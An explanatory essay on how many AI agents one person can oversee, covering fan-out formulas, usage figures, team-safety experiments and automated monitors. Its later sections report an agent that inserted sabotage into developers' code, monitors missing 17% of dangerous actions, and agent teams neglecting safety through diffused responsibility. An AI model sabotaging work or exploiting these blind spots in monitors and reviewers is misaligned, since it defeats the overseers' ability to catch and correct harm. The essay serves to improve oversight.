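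Letting agents run for longer raises the fan-out only if each hour of work also becomes quicker to check. If checking takes a fraction *k* of the running time, the fan-out is 1 + 1/*k*, however long the agent runs. An eight-hour run leaves far more to check than a short one. If checking takes a fifth as long as the work, as in the first example, the person needs 96 minutes, and the fan-out is (480 + 96) / 96, which is 6 again. It would be 121 if the eight hours of work still needed only four minutes of checking.

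Olsen and Goodrich saw the same problem with robots. A robot instructed in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gained nothing.

Faster agents reduce the fan-out. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes and checking still takes four, the fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. The person still checks 15 results an hour but needs fewer agents to produce them. The amount of work a person can check in an hour is therefore a better measure of what they can oversee than the number of agents.

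### From mazes to a swarm of 100

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested how many robots one person could keep moving at once. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around. With the planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. It fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a smaller screen made people scroll.

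Increasing the robots' speed lowered the average, as the formula predicts. For robots that bounced off obstacles, a fivefold increase reduced it from 4.4 to 1.6. Olsen and Wood also found signs that each robot takes more effort to supervise as the number of robots grows, because the person has to choose which one to help and recall its situation.

Later researchers mostly found that the simple formula is too optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time drones spend waiting for their operator, which lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even when operators dealt only with exceptions, including waiting times lowered the prediction by 36%. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or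 not* (2014) put the fan-out at only 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't.

The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its user thinks it can. An employee who expects the coding agent to go wrong after five minutes will check it after five minutes, even if it could have worked for 20. If each check takes four minutes, the fan-out is 2.25.

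*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on a military research exercise in which one person supervised a swarm of that size. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. ZME Science reports that the overload came more from devising new tactics and reassigning tasks than from the number of robots. Because each of a swarm commander's decisions can cover many robots, the exercise doesn't show that one person could check a hundred separate pieces of work.

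### How many agents people run

Several sources now report how many AI agents people use at once. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses 30 days of activity data from Claude Code users at many companies. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents. Buteau summarises OpenAI's figures for its own agent, Codex.

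| Source | Users | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Heaviest of seven staff | 2.3 on average |
| METR | The other six | 1.1 to 1.5 on average |
| Jellyfish Research | All users | 84% never had more than two; 4.7% reached four or more |
| Long and colleagues | 14 experienced users | Usually three; most had never run more than eight |
| Buteau | Codex users outside OpenAI | About two thirds ran one at a time |
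| Buteau | OpenAI's staff | 28.6% ran five or more during the week studied |

Most people run one or two agents at a time. Even users who sometimes ran four or more spent over 80% of their active time with only one running, according to Jellyfish Research. However, Jellyfish Research counted sessions, and a session can start other agents that it could not see.

People may run few agents because of budgets, habit or a lack of suitable tasks, so the low numbers aren't proof that they have reached the limit of their attention. The number can also change quickly. *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) describes a software engineer who limited himself to two agents in March 2026 because a third was too much to keep track of. Eleven weeks later he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less frazzled, and reviewing the code had become the bottleneck.

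Agents also need less help than they used to. Among Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If sessions stayed the same length, agents ran about 60% longer between interventions.

The heaviest users at OpenAI generate far more agent work than one person could follow. By June 2026, the top 1% regularly generated more than 60 hours of it in a day, according to OpenAI. Someone who spent ten hours reviewing that work would have at most ten minutes for each hour of it. That may be enough for a data analysis whose result is easy to verify, but it is very little for a change to a payment system.

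There are fewer figures for office work than for coding. OpenAI reports that people in non-programming jobs make up about a fifth of Codex users and mostly produce work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. Contracts don't come with tests as programs do, so one person may be able to supervise fewer agents that draft documents than agents that write code.

### More agents, but no more control

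Long and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 16 developers did two sets of six small programming tasks, with 20 minutes for each set. The developers used their usual kind of tools for one set and a dashboard for the other. The dashboard planned the work, summarised each agent's progress and flashed when an agent needed an answer.

With the dashboard, the peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3 and participants completed 63% more tasks per minute. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review the code, which was the step Duthu found hardest. The experiment is good evidence that a dashboard helps people start and track an extra agent, but it didn't test whether they could check that agent's work.

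In the interviews, developers said they most often missed error messages and requests for clarification. Missing a request only delays the work, since the agent does no harm while it waits. A missed error is more worrying when the agent carries on after it.

Supervisors who can't read all of an agent's work take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers skim, take the agent's plan as a guide to what it did, and take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. These are sensible ways to save time, but they fail together when the tests are incomplete. The 36 programmers who missed most of the hidden defects in one agent's code were each supervising a single agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that they ran generic checks when they should have looked for evidence of a particular fault.

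None of this research measures how many more errors people miss when they supervise five agents instead of one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Researchers could measure this by having people supervise one, two, four or eight agents for a full working day, planting the same share of errors in each agent's work, and counting how many the supervisors catch. Until then, it seems prudent to treat two to four agents as the range for work that a person checks, and companies that assign more should be able to say what they have stopped checking.

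A company may not notice that it has given a supervisor more agents than one person can oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can continue for a long time before a failure gets past the supervisor.

### Why agents are harder than a fleet of cars

An employee can start another AI agent in seconds, and that agent can start more, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy each car it adds. The code for autonomous ships allows for a review of a control centre's approval when the centre adds a ship, but there is no comparable review when an employee starts another agent.

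Agents also write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reader. Six agents writing at once would produce text roughly 40 to 50 times as fast as their supervisor could read it. Most of this text doesn't need to be read, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

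How many agents one person can supervise also depends on how varied the work is. Waymo's staff answer a few kinds of questions about streets. In *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More*, Ioannou (2026), a technology executive, describes having one agent change some code, another investigate a fault in a live system, a third work through a review and a fourth do research. Each agent needs him only "sometimes", but he has to call to mind a different problem every time he answers one.

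Work on fan-out often left out interference between robots. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, studied identical robots doing independent tasks. AI agents often do interfere with one another. Of the 16 participants in Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 had previously had agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. One developer they interviewed found that reconciling such edits took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. An extra agent can therefore increase the time needed to check all the others.

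Finally, many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake. Suppose fifty agents process invoices for fifty companies, and the model reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April. All fifty may pay the wrong invoices on the same morning. Comparing the agents with one another would not reveal the error, because they would all agree.

Self-driving cars can also share faults. Waymo, for example, had to repair the same school-bus fault in all 3,067 affected vehicles. With agents, a shared fault can affect companies that have nothing else in common, and it may also affect the AI that checks the payments. If each of fifty agents had an independent 1% chance of a serious error in each round, a supervisor would see one error every two rounds on average. If the agents fully shared the error, an average of 99 rounds in 100 would have no serious errors and one would have fifty at once.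 The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a supervisor with only enough capacity for that average would be overwhelmed by fifty simultaneous errors.

### Nine agents and no one responsible

A team of agents can also behave less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One agent managed the project and divided the job among the other eight, who were coders.

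In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, which put the average at $1,445 or more. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to balance them.

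The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. With two older models it was about 35 points lower, and with the other two it hardly differed. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the team on another task.

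Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander in an emergency leaves it to the others to help. The coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to repair it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the recommender.

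Many obvious remedies were unreliable. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work consistently helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With these changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task, but teams using one of the models still did worse than single agents on the recommender task.

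The study has clear limits. All five models came from Anthropic, which also funded the work, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, judged the transcripts. The two goals conflicted, so a lower safety score also meant lower costs. The study treats the single agent's balance between them as the right one, which is easy to accept when a missed case is fatal, but a company might reasonably prefer a different balance in other work.

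A human supervisor should check the assembled result, because someone who reviewed the eight modules one by one might approve all of them without learning that the whole program sends sick patients home. Checking the whole program also takes one review instead of eight.

### Mistakes that can wait

Agents have a large advantage over cars in that some of their work can wait for a supervisor. When a robotaxi needs help, it may be blocking an ambulance, so the control room needs enough staff for its busiest minutes. A finished piece of code can wait until the next morning, so the company needs only enough checking time over a day or a week, and a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout just makes the queue longer. This doesn't hold for agents that deal with customers in real time or respond to cyberattacks.

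A supervisor can also have an agent try a change on a copy of the system first, which isn't possible with a real street. The supervisor can then see the effects directly. For example, looking at 100 converted customer records is usually quicker than reading the program that converted them. Testing on a copy is one of the few ways to reduce checking time per hour of work and so raise the fan-out.

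Because many mistakes are reversible, a supervisor could save time by reviewing only irreversible actions and leaving the rest to tests and backups. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. As a rough example, fifty agents that each take 200 actions a day would take 10,000 in all, of which about 80 would be irreversible. At two minutes each, one person could review all 80 in two hours and 40 minutes.

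This is the best argument for letting one person oversee dozens of agents, but it depends on two conditions. The company has to recognise irreversible actions before they happen, which is fairly easy for payments and emails but much harder for a command whose effects depend on the rest of the system. Somebody also has to notice reversible mistakes while they can still be undone. If the invoice agents have been corrupting the accounts for a month, restoring the backup from before the mistake also loses a month of correct entries. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks may be impossible after some consequential actions, and that emergency stops may not work as well for agents as for older systems.

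### Sharing, capping and sampling

A robotaxi company needs far fewer supervisors if it pools them, because anyone in the pool can answer a question about a blocked lane. Pooling should also work for agents that send standard requests, such as a thousand agents resetting passwords. It works badly when the reviewer needs to know the project. Someone who has never seen the customer database would need far longer than four minutes to judge a change to it, and a large pool of slow reviewers may check less work than a few reviewers who know the project.

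A team should also have some spare capacity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, studied several operators sharing a group of robots, and their simulation suggests that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

A limit on the number of agents per person is easy to enforce but soon goes out of date, as Duthu's did within eleven weeks. It also counts an agent that formats tables the same as one that edits a payment system. A limit on unchecked work would be better. For example, the company could stop an employee's agents from starting new tasks while three finished ones are waiting for review. Fast agents would pause automatically when their supervisor fell behind, and work by agents that other agents had started would count towards the same limit.

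Sampling means checking some results thoroughly instead of skimming them all. It is good at finding common mistakes. If 10% of results contain the same error, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of them. The programmers in the experiment with hidden defects found about 39% of them, and a reviewer with the same detection rate would have about an 86% chance of catching the error in that sample. If only 1% of results are wrong, the chance drops to 18%. Sampling is therefore useful for catching mistakes shared by agents running on one model, which are widespread once they occur, but it can't be the only protection against a rare disaster.

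A named person should be responsible for each agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents can act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can oversee. Naming that person does not solve this problem by itself. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the safety lead was responsible for other agents' work and had the authority to change it. A human supervisor similarly needs the power to stop the agents and to refuse more of them. Without that power, an employee who has to run twenty agents and answer for everything they do is in the position Elish describes, where the nearest human absorbs the blame.

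### A monitor that calls for help

An automated monitor, an AI that reads every action and passes only the suspicious ones to a person, could let one person supervise more agents than any other remedy. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight of a large group of agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention and gives this kind of escalation a central role.

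*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers already hand reviewing to agents more extensively than any other part of supervision. They often kept a human review at the end because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division in laboratory work, where agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs while people checked whether the results made physical sense. It therefore helps if the person checks something different from what the monitor checks, such as whether 412 refunds is a plausible number for one billing fault.

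Suppose a monitor checks the fifty agents' 10,000 daily actions, and ten of those actions are harmful (an invented figure). The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, the monitor would send the supervisor about 40 false alarms and eight correct alerts a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take about an hour and a half, so one person could cover all fifty agents and still have most of the day free.

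However, the supervisor may not act on the real alarms. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with an agent that inserted sabotage into their code. 94% of the developers failed to detect it, and even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. If the supervisor of the fifty agents did no better, they would approve four or five of the eight harmful actions that the monitor flagged. Including the two that the monitor missed, about six of the ten harmful actions would go ahead. The supervisor might do better than the developers, because ordinary mistakes may be easier to recognise than deliberate sabotage, or worse, because five false alarms for every real one may make people more careless. A monitor that blocks the action until the person gives a reason for allowing it would probably work better than one that only displays a warning.

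*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring alone finds problems without preventing them. If the monitor runs on the model that misread the invoice dates, it will probably misread them too. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, every reviewer ran on the same model as the coders, which may be one reason review helped so little. A monitor running on another developer's model would be safer, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes. For the invoices, a simple program that rejects any payment made before its due date would be better than either monitor.

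### If an AI chooses what the person sees

Under this arrangement, an AI monitor decides which of the fifty agents' 10,000 daily actions are unusual enough to need a human decision, and it flags fewer than 50 of them. The supervisor sees only the flagged actions and still decides whether each one goes ahead.

A monitor that doesn't recognise a harmful action raises no alarm, just as the shuttle with the slipped camera doesn't alert its technical supervisor. The shuttle's manufacturer at least has to test it before it carries passengers, but a company can use a monitor on its agents without showing anyone how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

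A person who relies on a monitor still provides some oversight. They can stop the agents, set rules for what the monitor must always escalate, and catch some of the problems it flags. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is right that keeping a human in the loop helps only if the human "can independently see into the loop". A supervisor whose only source of information is the monitor cannot check its judgement.

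Companies can give the supervisor some independent sources of information. Customers who receive a wrong refund should be able to reach the supervisor directly, as passengers in a Swiss shuttle can. The supervisor should also be able to see records that the agents can't edit, such as the bank's own list of payments. A company can also plant harmful actions in a test copy of the system and count how many the monitor escalates. This measures the monitor's miss rate much faster than waiting for real incidents.

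The supervisor should also review actions that the monitor has let through, chosen at random by ordinary software. At 50 a day, the supervisor would check 3,000 in 60 working days. If all 3,000 were harmless, the supervisor could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the unflagged actions was harmful. With 10,000 actions a day, almost ten harmful ones could still get through every day. The count also has to start again whenever the company changes the model.
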